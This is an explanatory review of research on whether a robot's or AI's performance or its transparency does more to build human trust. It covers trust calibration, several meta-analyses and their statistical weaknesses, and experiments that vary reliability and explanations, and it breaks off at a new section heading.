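# Does performance or transparency drive human trust in robots, and does the answer hold for AI agents?

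## What do trust, calibration, performance and transparency mean?

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined trust since the 1980s, first in automation and computers and later in robots. They want to know what leads people to depend on a machine, and whether they do so when the machine deserves it. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) pooled the results of earlier studies and found that trust was more strongly associated with a robot's performance than with its other features, its surroundings or the person using it. The study did not compare performance with transparency, which is how far a system lets people see its state, reasons, plans and uncertainty, though readers often take it to show that performance matters more. The question of which matters more now also comes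 up for AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human input.

Hancock and colleagues begin with two American military robots. One was a bomb-disposal robot. Its unit named it Sgt. Talon, promoted it and awarded it Purple Hearts, the medal for soldiers wounded or killed in action. The other, which the paper calls SWORD (usually SWORDS), carried a machine gun. The Army sent it to Iraq in 2007, but according to the paper, soldiers never used it in the field because it had malfunctioned and moved unexpectedly, and they did not trust it to work safely in dangerous situations.

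According to the online magazine Strange Horizons, SWORDS was almost entirely a standard Talon chassis with an off-the-shelf, remote-controlled gun mount bolted on top. Soldiers knew the chassis well, but the gun was new and made a stray movement more dangerous.

Accounts of what went wrong differ. *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* (Magnuson) reported that Kevin Fahey, the Army executive in charge of ground combat systems, told a robotics conference that the turret had moved without a command. Fahey said the gun had never fired by itself, but "everybody lost confidence in it." The manufacturer, Foster-Miller, denied that any such movement had happened in Iraq. It admitted to three minor movement faults during earlier testing in the United States, one of them due to a loose wire, and said it had fixed them all. An Army official quoted in *Pandora's Box* (Shay, 2010) said that one division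 used the robots for surveillance and guard duty, but never used the gun in combat. The Army did not publicly explain why the trial stopped.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, either another person or a machine, will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) adopt this definition in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust*, the longer Army report of the robot study, but note that researchers have not agreed on one. By this definition, someone who watches a film of a bomb-disposal robot may form an opinion of it but hardly trusts or distrusts it, because they have nothing at stake.

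Other scholars define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or as the act of doing so. Lee and See separate trust from both, using a scheme from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. In this scheme, information and experience shape a person's beliefs, which lead to an attitude, then to an intention, and then, if circumstances allow, to behavior. Trust is the attitude, and reliance is the behavior of following the system's output, accepting it, or leaving it unchecked.

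People can trust a machine without relying on it. An operator may trust an automated controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance, whatever people think of the machine. Lee and See therefore warn against treating reliance as a direct measure of trust.

SWORDS is a good example of the confusion. Hancock and colleagues present its lack of use as a case of soldiers' distrust. But Magnuson reported that senior Army leaders, uneasy about safety, had the robots placed in fixed positions behind sandbags, and that the Army had not yet worked out tactics for armed ground robots. A soldier under those orders could have trusted SWORDS completely and still not sent it on patrol. The record shows that the Army did not rely on the robot in combat, but it is much weaker evidence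 of what the soldiers who worked with it believed.

Trust belongs to the person and trustworthiness to the machine. Lee and See use "trustworthiness" as another name for the automation's capabilities, which do not change when a unit gives its robot a medal.

### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See grouped the bases for trust described in fourteen earlier works, most of them about trust between people, into three kinds of information that people use when deciding whether to trust a machine. Performance is what the system does, now and in the past, including its reliability, predictability and ability. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as the designers intended.

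A soldier deciding whether to send a Talon toward a suspected bomb could draw on all of these. The robot's record with earlier bombs is performance information. The fact that an operator steers it by radio, using a signal that concrete walls weaken, is process information. The fact that its makers designed it to handle explosives is purpose information, but that would give someone little reason to trust the same chassis as a gun platform.

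Asking whether performance or transparency drives trust is roughly asking whether people base their trust on what a system does or on how it works, which is its process. Explanations, which state or display why a system gave an output or took an action, are the most familiar way to give people information about process. But a transparent system can also display its past success rate, which is performance information, or its designers' intentions, which concern purpose. People also form ideas about process without a display, by watching a robot work and guessing at the mechanism. Or they learn about the mechanism and guess how well the robot will do. Lee and See expect trust to suffer when such guesses clash with what people then observe.

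Predictability is especially hard to classify. Lee and See name it as part of performance, but when they sort the earlier literature, they put one author's "predictability" under process. Suppose a robot's screen shows where it will turn next. The robot drives no better than before, but the person beside it can now anticipate the turn. An experimenter could reasonably report the result as an effect of transparency or of predictability. The label may not show what the experimenter changed, so a reader comparing studies has to check.

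Lee and See also do not treat the kinds of information as competing. Drawing on studies of trust between people, they argue that trust based on several kinds can be quite stable, while trust based on only one can be fragile. If so, a person who knows only that a robot has worked so far has little reason to keep trusting it when it fails.

Hancock and colleagues group robot-related factors differently, into performance and attributes. Performance covers behavior, dependability, reliability, predictability, failure rates, false alarms and level of automation, meaning how much the robot does by itself. Attributes include humanlike features, personality, type of robot, adaptability, and how close the robot is to the person. Their comparison is therefore between how well a robot works and what it is like to be around.

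Performance covers capability and reliability. Capability is what a system can do at its best or on average, and reliability is how consistently it succeeds across repeated runs, similar tasks and changed conditions. Climbing a staircase once shows that a robot is capable of it, but the robot must climb repeatedly, on both wet and dry steps, to show that it is reliable.

### Misuse, disuse and calibration

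In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named the two ways reliance on automation goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that people stop monitoring it or let it bias their decisions. The word implies no bad intent. Disuse is neglecting automation or using it too little. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the potential benefit.

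False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who overlook how rare the danger is. A detector might catch 99 percent of real faults and sound falsely on 1 percent of normal checks. If one check in a thousand involves a real fault, a thousand checks will produce about one true alarm and ten false ones. The detector is accurate by most standards, but an operator who responds to its alarms will find nothing wrong about ten times out of eleven, and may well start to ignore it.

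Misuse and disuse are behaviors, and trust is the attitude behind them. Lee and See use the term calibration for the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. A person overtrusts a system when their trust exceeds its capabilities and undertrusts it when their trust falls short of them (Lee and See call this "distrust"). In an example from Hancock and colleagues, a well-calibrated team knows that its robot has trouble with certain obstacles and watches it more closely on difficult ground.

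Calibration can look good on average and still be of little use. For example, a person might expect every robot to succeed 80 percent of the time, when half of the robots succeed 65 percent of the time and the other half 95 percent. The person is right on average but cannot tell a good robot from a poor one. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that large differences in systems' capability produce only small differences in trust.

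They add another quality, specificity, which is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of a system or a particular moment. Soldiers who trusted the Talon chassis to drive but not the gun mount to hold still would have had high functional specificity. A driver who trusts a car's lane-keeping less as soon as fog sets in has high temporal specificity, because the trust changes with the conditions.

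People who are generally ready to trust are not necessarily careless users. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that used a questionnaire to measure people's complacency toward automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, those who scored high on complacency detected 53.4 percent of its failures, while the others detected only 18.7 percent. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility for further study, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the system they are using.

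Judging whether trust is calibrated requires facts about the machine as well as the person, and the facts about SWORDS are disputed. If Foster-Miller had fixed the faults before the robots reached Iraq, the Army's loss of confidence may have been undertrust. But if the turret was still moving without a command, the Army's doubts were well calibrated, and keeping the robots off patrol was sensible rather than disuse.

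### Measuring the strength of an effect

Studies of trust usually report their results as effect sizes, which are standard measures of how strong a relation is. Two common ones are r and d.

The correlation r describes how closely two quantities rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to +1, and 0 means no straight-line relation. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other. An r of 0.25 between a robot's reliability and people's trust would mean that reliability accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in trust, and an r of 0.40 would mean 16 percent.

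The measure d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. For example, suppose people rate their trust on a scale from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 1 point. If those who worked with a dependable robot average 5.0 and those who worked with an erratic one average 4.5, d is 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, a person picked at random from the first group would report more trust than a person picked at random from the second about 64 percent of the time. At a d of 0.8, the figure is about 71 percent.

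Hancock and colleagues, following the statistician Jacob Cohen, count an r up to 0.10 or a d up to 0.20 as small, an r of 0.25 or a d of 0.50 as medium, and an r of at least 0.40 or a d of at least 0.80 as large. Their average correlation between performance and trust, 0.34, is between medium and large. A correlation doesn't show which factor causes the other, since people who already trust a robot may rate its performance generously. A d from an experiment that randomly assigns people to a better or worse robot is stronger evidence that the difference in robots caused the difference in trust.

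In both measures, as Hancock and colleagues use them, a higher positive number means more trust but not necessarily better calibration. For example, a friendly voice that made people trust an unreliable robot more would produce a positive d, but would also make those people more likely to misuse the robot.

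## What did the 2011 meta-analysis find, and has it held up?

Before 2011, reviewers had described the research on trust in robots without pooling its numbers. Hancock and colleagues then conducted a meta-analysis, which combines the effect sizes of many studies into a weighted average. Later meta-analyses also found that performance matters, but they give much less support to the idea that it matters most, for which the 2011 evidence was already thin.

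### Choosing and sorting the studies

Hancock and colleagues searched library databases, Google Scholar and the technical reports of the US Army Research Laboratory for work on robots and trust. They also checked reference lists and asked experts from the military, industry and universities what they had missed. They used this reading and the experts' advice to list factors that might affect trust. Then they searched again, combining "robot" and "trust" with 21 further terms, including "failure rate," "false alarm," "predictability," "workload," "culture" and "anthropomorphism" (humanlike appearance or behavior).

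The meta-analysis included only studies that measured trust in a robot as an outcome, had people watch or interact with the robot in person or virtually, and reported enough data to calculate an effect size. It excluded studies of decision aids, such as software that recommends an answer, because decision aids, unlike robots, usually can't move around and act on their surroundings.

According to the Army report of the same analysis, Hancock and colleagues started with 168 articles and kept only 19, published between 1996 and 2010. Of the 149 they excluded, 78 dealt with trust in something other than a robot, 42 contained no data, 23 did not measure trust as an outcome, and 6 reported too few numbers.

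The researchers labeled each result with the factor it concerned, such as reliability or robot personality, and sorted the factors into three groups. Robot factors cover the robot's performance and attributes. Human factors cover people's abilities and characteristics, including expertise, age and attitudes toward robots. Environmental factors cover the task and the team, including the team's culture and communication.

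The 2011 meta-analysis analyzed correlations and experiments separately and gave more weight to more precise results. Ten papers supplied 69 correlations, and eleven experimental studies supplied 47 differences between groups. J. M. Ross's 2008 dissertation alone supplied 26 of the correlations and 12 of the group differences.

### The results

The meta-analysis found the following average correlations, each with a 95% interval. A narrower interval means a more precise estimate, and an interval that includes zero is compatible with no relation.

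| Factors | Studies | Average r | 95% interval | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All factors | 10 | +0.26 | 0.21 to 0.31 | 1,228 |
| Robot, all | 8 | +0.24 | 0.16 to 0.31 | 882 |
| Robot, performance | 5 | +0.34 | 0.25 to 0.43 | 607 |
| Robot, attributes | 5 | +0.03 | −0.09 to 0.15 | 686 |
| Environment | 4 | +0.11 | 0.02 to 0.20 | 645 |
| Human | 7 | +0.09 | 0.00 to 0.19 | 727 |

The experiments gave these differences between groups:

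| Factors | Studies | Average d | 95% interval | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All factors | 11 | +0.71 | 0.53 to 0.89 | 1,567 |
| Robot, all | 8 | +0.67 | 0.48 to 0.85 | 1,119 |
| Robot, performance | 2 | +0.71 | none given | 554 |
| Robot, attributes | 8 | +0.47 | 0.28 to 0.65 | 1,119 |
| Environment | 5 | +0.47 | 0.23 to 0.71 | 609 |
| Human | 2 | −0.02 | none given | 202 |

In both tables, performance is more strongly related to trust than attributes are. The gap is wide in the correlations, where performance is associated with about 12 percent of the variation in trust and attributes with almost none. The gap is narrower in the experiments. Hancock and colleagues concluded that designers could influence trust most by changing how a robot performs. They found little evidence that the characteristics of the person matter, but warned that this could reflect a shortage of studies.

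The 2011 meta-analysis wrongly states that the intervals for both the human and environmental correlations include zero, and concludes from this that neither is strongly associated with trust. The interval it reports for the environment runs from 0.02 to 0.20, which excludes zero. That correlation is still small, but in the experiments the environment had as large an average effect as the robot's attributes.

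The figure for human factors, −0.02, is even harder to accept. It combines two experimental studies. One found almost no difference in trust between men and women (+0.01), and the other found that older adults trusted a household robot much less than young adults did (−0.88). For their weighted average to be −0.02, the gender study would have to count nearly thirty times as much as the age study. Whatever the explanation, the near-zero average obscures a large effect of age.

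### What the performance figures rest on

Hancock and colleagues note that the experimental result for performance comes from only two studies, so it may be unstable. They are somewhat reassured that both studies found a sizable effect (0.71 and 0.74). But the two studies changed different things, so their agreement means less than it seems to.

One was Ross's dissertation, *Moderators of trust and reliance across multiple decision aids*, which compared more reliable systems with less reliable ones. Its nine results range from −0.08 to 1.12. The title suggests that it studied the kind of system that the selection rules excluded. But the Army report's summary of it mentions robots, so Ross may have presented some of the aids to participants as robots.

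The other was a 2010 experiment by Tsui, Desai and Yanco. Participants watched a video of someone passing different robots and rated how much they trusted each one, according to *Framing Factors*, a 2015 review by Cameron, Aitken and colleagues of how researchers study trust in robots. Hancock and colleagues put six of the experiment's results under performance, labeled them "behaviors," and summarized them as showing that people trusted slower behavior more than faster behavior. A slow robot may feel safer to walk past, but being slow doesn't make it better at its job. So only one experiment in the meta-analysis tested whether people trust a robot more when it is more reliable, and that experiment may have been about decision aids.

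The correlations come from five studies with very different results. Averaging the values that Hancock and colleagues list for each study gives 0.86, 0.62, 0.20, 0.03 and −0.44. The two highest come from *Pilot opinions of cockpit automation issues* (Tenney, Rogers and Pew, 1998) and *The influence of task load and automation trust on deception detection* (Biros, Daly and Gunsch, 2004). Judging by their titles, both concern automation in general rather than robots. The unweighted average of the other three is slightly below zero.

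Some disagreement between studies is normal, because each tests a limited number of people and its result varies by chance, which is called sampling error. If all the studies were measuring the same relation, sampling error would explain most of the spread in their results, or at least 75 percent by a common rule of thumb. For the performance correlations it explains about 3 percent. Nearly all the spread therefore seems to come from differences between the studies, such as the machine, the task or the questions people answered, although five studies are too few to estimate this well.

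This makes 0.34 a poor guide to what the next study would find. It also makes the published interval of 0.25 to 0.43 look too narrow. A rough interval based on the variance that Hancock and colleagues report, allowing for real differences among the five studies, runs from about −0.2 to +0.9. The true average could be zero or much larger than 0.34.

The low figure for attributes is also fragile, because Ross supplied 15 of its 22 correlations, most of them close to zero. In the other four studies, the average correlation between attributes and trust ranged from 0.12 to 0.73. If every study counts equally, the average is 0.25 for performance and 0.28 for attributes. Giving larger studies more weight is standard and usually sensible, so this calculation doesn't replace the published one, but the ranking depends too heavily on the weights to be secure.

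Averaging can also hide the effect of a robot's attributes. A positive effect of reliability means that people trust more reliable robots more. Robot types have no such order, so whether a comparison between a wheelchair and a large autonomous robot comes out positive or negative depends on which machine the researcher puts first. Tsui and colleagues' comparisons of robot types range from −0.94 to +0.42, and such values partly cancel out when averaged. The average for attributes could therefore be small even if people care a great deal about what type of robot they are dealing with.

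Finally, nearly all the studies measured trust with a questionnaire that people filled in once, after a single session. Those studies can't show how people's trust grew, or how it changed when the robot failed and then recovered. Hancock and colleagues also caution that people who say they trust a robot do not always act accordingly.

### Transparency was not in the comparison

Neither "transparency" nor "explanation" was among the 21 additional search terms, and neither word appears in the labels that Hancock and colleagues gave to the 116 effect sizes. The meta-analysis therefore has no average for transparency to compare with the one for performance.

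Some of the research they collected was close to the subject of transparency. *Nonverbal leakage in robots*, a 2009 study by Mutlu and colleagues, examined how robots reveal their intentions through seemingly unintentional behavior. That is arguably a form of transparency, but the meta-analysts classified the study's one result under the person's attention and engagement. They also found a 2007 master's thesis, *Increasing operator trust through knowledge*, but excluded it because it did not report enough data.

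Cameron and colleagues counted 33 factors in the scheme that Hancock's team used, and they list transparency as one of the performance-based factors. On that classification, an experiment showing that people trust more transparent robots more would have raised the average for performance. It makes no sense to say that performance matters more than transparency under this scheme, because transparency is part of performance.

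Their main objection is that the factors overlap. The list separates "behavior" from dependability, failure rate and false alarms, even though a robot's failures are part of its behavior. An operator's workload counts as a human factor, but task complexity and multitasking, which psychologists use to increase workload, count as environmental factors. A reviewer may therefore be unable to tell which factor a new experiment tested.

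This objection weakens some conclusions more than others. Confusing dependability with failure rate does not affect the average for performance, since both are performance factors. But confusing factors from different groups can change the ranking. For example, a screen that shows where a robot will turn next could count as predictability, which belongs to performance, or as communication, which belongs to the environment.

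Cameron and colleagues also argue that experiments often change more than the researchers intend. They discuss a well-known series in which volunteers ran a simulated orange juice pasteurization plant. The volunteers had to keep a log while controlling the plant by hand or leaving it to automation. The experimenters then introduced faults, which made the system less reliable but also gave the volunteers more to do and think about. Lost trust is therefore only one possible reason for a volunteer to switch to manual control. These experiments studied automation rather than robots, so they were not part of the 2011 averages, but the same problem arises whenever a researcher makes a robot fail.

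They propose giving up the search for a general list of factors and beginning each experiment with a particular user doing a particular job. That would make single experiments easier to interpret but harder to pool, and a designer who has to choose between improving a robot and explaining it would still need some general guidance.

### Later work on automation and robots

Several of the same researchers later updated the analysis. In *A Meta-Analysis Of Factors Influencing The Development Of Trust In Automation*, Schaefer, Chen and colleagues (2016) widened it from robots to automation of all kinds, which gave them far more experiments to work with. They drew 164 comparisons between conditions from 30 studies, and 63 correlations from another set of 16.

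In *Evolving Trust in Robots*, Hancock, Kessler and colleagues (2021) returned to robots and kept the three groups of factors, with "context" in place of "environment." They also identified several additional factors that significantly influence trust. By then researchers had begun to run experiments on transparency. The paper's references include a 2014 study of how transparency affects trust in robots and a 2017 study of transparency in a robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers.

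In *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, a separate group, McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), tested the idea that performance matters most for trust. They modeled their search on the 2011 one and covered studies from 2011 to mid-2020. From more than 5,000 records, they kept 21 studies, which supplied 36 effect sizes. They measured effects with Hedges' g, a version of d corrected for small samples. After they removed four extreme results, the average was 0.33, so the features that researchers had varied tended to raise trust moderately.

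McKenna and colleagues then sorted the studies by what made the user vulnerable. When people had to rely on a robot without knowing how competent it was, the average effect was 0.49, which differed significantly from zero. The other averages did not: about 0.26 when the robot asked for personal information, about the same in games played for money, and 0.13 when people were close to a large, heavy robot. McKenna and colleagues concluded that researchers who want to build trust should focus on improving robots' performance.

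Their data do not support this conclusion. The four averages did not differ significantly (p = 0.53), so the ranking could easily be due to chance. More importantly, the categories describe the situation people were in, not what the experimenters changed. In the competence category, experimenters compared a robot with a tablet computer, a male or female voice with a baseline, steady with averted gaze, and a robot that made vulnerable remarks with one that made neutral remarks. One study did compare a robot whose algorithm learned with one whose algorithm did not, but its very large effect (3.03) was one of the four results the researchers removed as extreme. None of the category's remaining comparisons was between a robot that did its job well and one that did it badly.

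The same category also seems to include a test of transparency. Three of its effect sizes (0.18, 0.39 and 0.39) come from a 2014 experiment by Sanders and colleagues with conditions called "minimal," "contextual" and "constant." This is very probably the study that *Evolving Trust in Robots* cites as *The influence of modality and transparency on trust in human-robot interaction*. If so, the effect of telling people more about the robot has again helped raise an average that readers will take to be about performance.

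### Trust in AI

The first of these teams then pooled data from 65 articles on chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and plain algorithms in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues, 2021). Factors in all three groups predicted trust significantly, including human factors, for which the 2011 study had found little evidence. Reliability and anthropomorphism were both significant predictors. Kaplan and colleagues stress that some factors that influence trust have no bearing on how well the AI performs.

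Hancock (2021) summarized the same analysis in *Trust in AI*, a talk at the US National Academies. He said reliability was still critical, but called the body of rigorous research on trust in AI "threadbare." He also warned that people could use the model to increase trust even in malevolent systems.

A newer and larger meta-analysis gives separate figures for performance and transparency. Yu (2025), in *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, a doctoral thesis from Nanyang Technological University, pooled 592 effect sizes from 104 articles. Yu defined performance as the AI's competence at its task, including accuracy, reliability and usefulness. Transparency was the extent to which people can see the AI's rules and inner logic, and included explanations. Yu's averages are all correlations, adjusted for measurement error, with experimental results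 converted to the same scale.

| Studies of trust in AI | Performance | Transparency |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.24 (0.18 to 0.30), 68 studies | 0.26 (0.21 to 0.31), 66 studies |
| Experiments | 0.15 (0.09 to 0.20), 29 studies | 0.25 (0.20 to 0.30), 61 studies |
| Correlational studies | 0.36 (0.25 to 0.47), 38 studies | 0.47 (0.12 to 0.81), 5 studies |

Across all the studies, performance and transparency are about equally related to trust. In experiments, which are better evidence of cause and effect, transparency has the larger effect, and the two intervals barely overlap. The 2011 meta-analysis found an experimental effect of d = 0.71 for performance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33 if the groups are equal in size. Yu's figure is less than half that.

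The estimate for anthropomorphism has also risen. In 2011 the attributes of robots, including humanlike features, had an average correlation with trust of 0.03. Yu found 0.32 for anthropomorphism, or 0.28 without one extreme study. That is slightly higher than the figure for performance, but the intervals overlap so much that the order means little. Of the factors that Yu grouped under the AI itself, the quality of the AI's information had the highest average correlation, at 0.37. This category covers how rich, precise and personalized the information is, so it is not easy to separate from performance.

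Trust in AI correlated most strongly, at 0.70, with people's perception of the AI's ability, which Yu counted separately as part of perceived trustworthiness. The next strongest average correlations were with a personal factor, attitude toward technology (0.65), and a factor in people's surroundings, the belief that people important to them want them to use AI (0.57). Most of the older categories of human difference still matter little, and the average correlations for age, gender and education were all within 0.05 of zero. Correlations between attitudes need some discounting, because a person who answers one question about technology favorably is likely to answer the next one favorably too.

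The same caution applies to perceived ability, and it helps explain why performance seems less closely tied to trust in experiments than in correlational studies. In correlational studies, people often rate both the AI's performance and their trust in it. Experiments change the system's actual accuracy, and people may not notice the difference or may give it little weight. Yu based this contrast between the two kinds of study on intervals that do not overlap, but a regression test of it was not significant, so its size is uncertain.

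The correlation between performance and trust also depended on how researchers measured trust. It averaged 0.28 when they measured trust as an attitude, but only 0.14 when they measured behavior, such as following the AI's suggestions. It was also higher in studies conducted in person (0.40) than online (0.21), although only seven were in person. A short online task may give people too few chances to see a system succeed or fail.

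Across four studies, people who trusted the AI more tended to do worse at the task, with an average correlation of −0.38. In one study, participants designed meals with an AI's help, and those who trusted it more were more likely to rely on its incorrect predictions. Yu takes this as a possible sign of overtrust, but four studies is a small sample, and they provide little evidence about systems that are nearly always right.

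Yu's search ended in April 2023, before most research on chatbots like ChatGPT had appeared, so the averages come mostly from studies of earlier kinds of AI. The correlations also vary widely between studies. Yu estimates that in 80 percent of settings, the true correlation with trust lies between −0.09 and 0.56 for performance and between 0.01 and 0.51 for transparency.

The averages also don't compare performance and transparency directly. Yu's figures for the two come largely from different sets of experiments, and each depends on how big a change the experimenters made. Cutting a system's success rate from 95 to 50 percent should affect trust more than cutting it to 90 percent, and a full display of a system's reasoning may affect trust more than a one-line note. To find out which factor matters more in a given task, researchers have to vary both in the same experiment.

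## What happens when a robot's reliability and its transparency are both varied?

Before researchers can vary a robot's reliability and transparency in the same experiment, they have to decide what a more transparent robot would show people. Much of the military research follows a model that Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, developed for the US Army. They adapted it from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which describes how people perceive what is around them, understand what it means and project what will happen next. The model has three levels of information, one to help with each of these. A robot leading a soldier to a supply drop might give messages like the following:

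| Level | What the robot shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its state, goals and planned actions | "I'm turning right, toward the river." |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints on it | "The riverbed has dried up, so this way is faster." |
| 3 | The outcome it projects, and how uncertain that is | "We should arrive two minutes early. I'm 80% sure the riverbed is firm enough to cross." |

The levels can be provided separately. For example, a soldier with seconds to decide may need only the robot's plan and its likely result.

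The third level also covers the robot's reliability and past record, so it overlaps with performance. *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, 2021) counts transparency as a performance factor, as Cameron and colleagues do. An experiment can still separate transparency from performance by varying the robot's display and its error rate independently.

Chen and colleagues expect people to trust an unreliable robot less when they can see more of how it works. In their view, a good display leads people to accept the robot's correct suggestions and override its wrong ones. This could raise or lower average trust.

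### Watching a robot make mistakes

One of the Army's test cases was the Autonomous Squad Member, a small ground robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. In simulations, participants followed the robot's progress on four versions of a display. The first showed the robot's state and plans, the second added the main reason for its actions, the third added predictions, and the fourth added how uncertain its information was. Both *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* and a later review, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), report that people trusted the robot more when the display added predictions to plans and reasons. According to the review, the display version accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in trust. Adding uncertainty lowered trust slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant.

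Research of this kind had mostly used robots that made no mistakes. Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020), in *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*, included robots that made mistakes. Participants looked out for targets while watching a simulated squad of soldiers and a robot cross a training course. The soldiers always responded correctly to events on the course, but in some runs the robot misread the situation and did the wrong thing. Every participant saw both reliable and unreliable robots, with more and less transparent displays.

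When the robot made errors, people trusted it less, thought less of it and expected it to be less reliable in future. They also became less sure of their own judgments about it. Neither reliability nor transparency affected how well they spotted targets, their workload or how well they followed the situation.

According to the Army Research Laboratory's public summary of the study, *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), people's ratings of the robot slowly recovered as long as it made no more errors, but their confidence in those ratings stayed low for the rest of the trials. More transparency raised trust only when the robot was collecting or filtering information.

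The title of that summary fits the results, but the experiment gave transparency little chance to affect trust. Even the less transparent robot explained its actions, the reasons for them and the outcomes it predicted. The more transparent version added the logic behind its decisions. Wright and colleagues were therefore comparing the effect of a visible mistake with the effect of some extra detail in an explanation. A robot that explained nothing might have lost far more trust.

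Participants also only watched the robot and made no decisions with its help, so they could not use its reasoning to protect themselves from its errors. Because the effects of an error last, a design in which everyone sees both kinds of robot may understate them. Someone who has just seen one robot fail may give the next one a lower rating even if it makes no mistakes.

### Explanations people can use

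*The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) reports an online experiment in which each participant searched a simulated town with a robot scout, in three missions of eight buildings each. At each building, the robot announced whether it was safe to enter. The participant then decided whether to spend about 30 seconds putting on protective gear. Entering a dangerous building without it was fatal, and the team had to search the whole town again.

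One version of the robot was always right. The other had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so it sometimes called a dangerous building safe.

The explanations came from the robot's decision model, a partially observable Markov decision problem (the "POMDP" of the title), which is a standard way to choose actions when part of the situation is hidden. The robot used its sensor readings to calculate the probability that the building was dangerous. It then estimated the injury and delay likely to follow from announcing "safe" or "dangerous" and chose the announcement with the better expected result. A program wrote each explanation by inserting one or more of these readings or calculated values into a prewritten sentence.

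Some participants received only the announcement. Others also learned what the robot's chemical sensor and camera had found, or what those two sensors and a microphone had found. A fourth group learned how sure the robot was, in messages such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment." After each mission, participants rated their trust in the robot's ability on a scale from 1 to 7. These were the averages for the faulty robot:

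| Explanation | Trust | Advice followed | Correct decisions | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.31 | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52% |
| Two sensors | 4.28 | 77.0% | 74.0% | 43% |
| Three sensors | 6.07 | 81.5% | 87.0% | 94% |
| Confidence | 6.15 | 84.6% | 91.9% | 97% |

Reports from three sensors and the confidence figure each raised trust by nearly two points and greatly improved people's decisions. Reports from two sensors did neither. With two sensors, a participant who doubted the camera learned that it had detected no gunmen, but still didn't know whether to put on the gear. With the microphone as well, the participant might learn that the camera had detected nothing but the microphone had picked up an unfriendly conversation inside. The confidence figure helped in a similar way, because it fell when the sensors disagreed.

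Explanations made no significant difference to trust or decisions when the robot was faultless. People who received none already rated it 6.39 out of 7.

Without explanations, people rated their trust in the faultless robot about two points higher than in the faulty one. When both robots gave explanations that reported their confidence, the gap was 0.03 points. This looks like overtrust, since the faulty robot gave wrong advice just as often with explanations as without them. A companion paper, Wang, Pynadath and Hill's *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, suggests that people may have trusted the robot more because the explanations had made it more useful.

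People's decisions support this interpretation. According to the companion paper, the faulty robot was wrong in 16.7 percent of cases, so someone who always followed it would have been right about 83 percent of the time. People who received no explanation were right only 72 percent of the time.

The published averages also allow a rough estimate of how often people rejected right and wrong advice, although the restarted missions may have changed the mix of buildings. Without an explanation, people rejected about 43 percent of the wrong advice and about 22 percent of the right advice. When the robot reported its confidence, they rejected about 72 percent of the wrong advice and about 4 percent of the right advice. The total share of advice people followed did not differ significantly between the groups, so it does not show either change.

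Wang and colleagues excluded 18 of their 220 participants for incomplete data, all from groups that received explanations. If people who disliked the explanations were more likely to leave, the remaining ratings would be too favorable. The groups that received the two helpful kinds of explanation also took part in a later round than the group that received none, so the comparison between them was not fully randomized.

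The researchers also measured transparency by asking people whether they understood how the robot made decisions, without testing whether they did. Among people who received no explanation, those with the faultless robot rated their understanding at 5.82 out of 7, and those with the faulty robot at 3.66. People seem to feel that they understand a machine when it keeps being right, even without an explanation, so these ratings are a poor way to separate transparency from performance.

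### Early and late failures

Wang and colleagues averaged their ratings over three missions, so their figures do not show how trust changed over time. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) made a robot less reliable during different parts of a search-and-rescue task. Participants could adjust the robot's autonomy, meaning how much it did by itself. The drops in reliability affected their trust, how often and when they adjusted the autonomy, and how well they thought they had done.

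Their statistical analysis also found, less expectedly, that participants' trust was more strongly related to their own actions than to the robot's performance. When people share control of a robot, they may have trouble separating how well it is working from how well they are driving it. A person who only watches a robot, as in the experiment by Wright and colleagues, does not have this problem.

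A single trust rating at the end of a task may give too much weight to the first or last thing that happened. In a follow-up, *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) therefore asked for ratings every 25 seconds while the robot was running. Early drops in reliability lowered trust much more than later ones, so people could trust two robots with the same overall failure rate differently, depending on when the failures happened.

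The follow-up also dealt with feedback about the robot's confidence, a form of transparency. According to a report on the wider project in the grants database Grantome, feedback on the robot's status can improve trust, though it adds to the operator's workload. But the report also says that operators trusted the robot more when they were less aware of the situation around it. A display that makes people more aware could therefore reduce trust in the robot if it reveals problems they would otherwise have missed.

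### A surprise, with and without a reason

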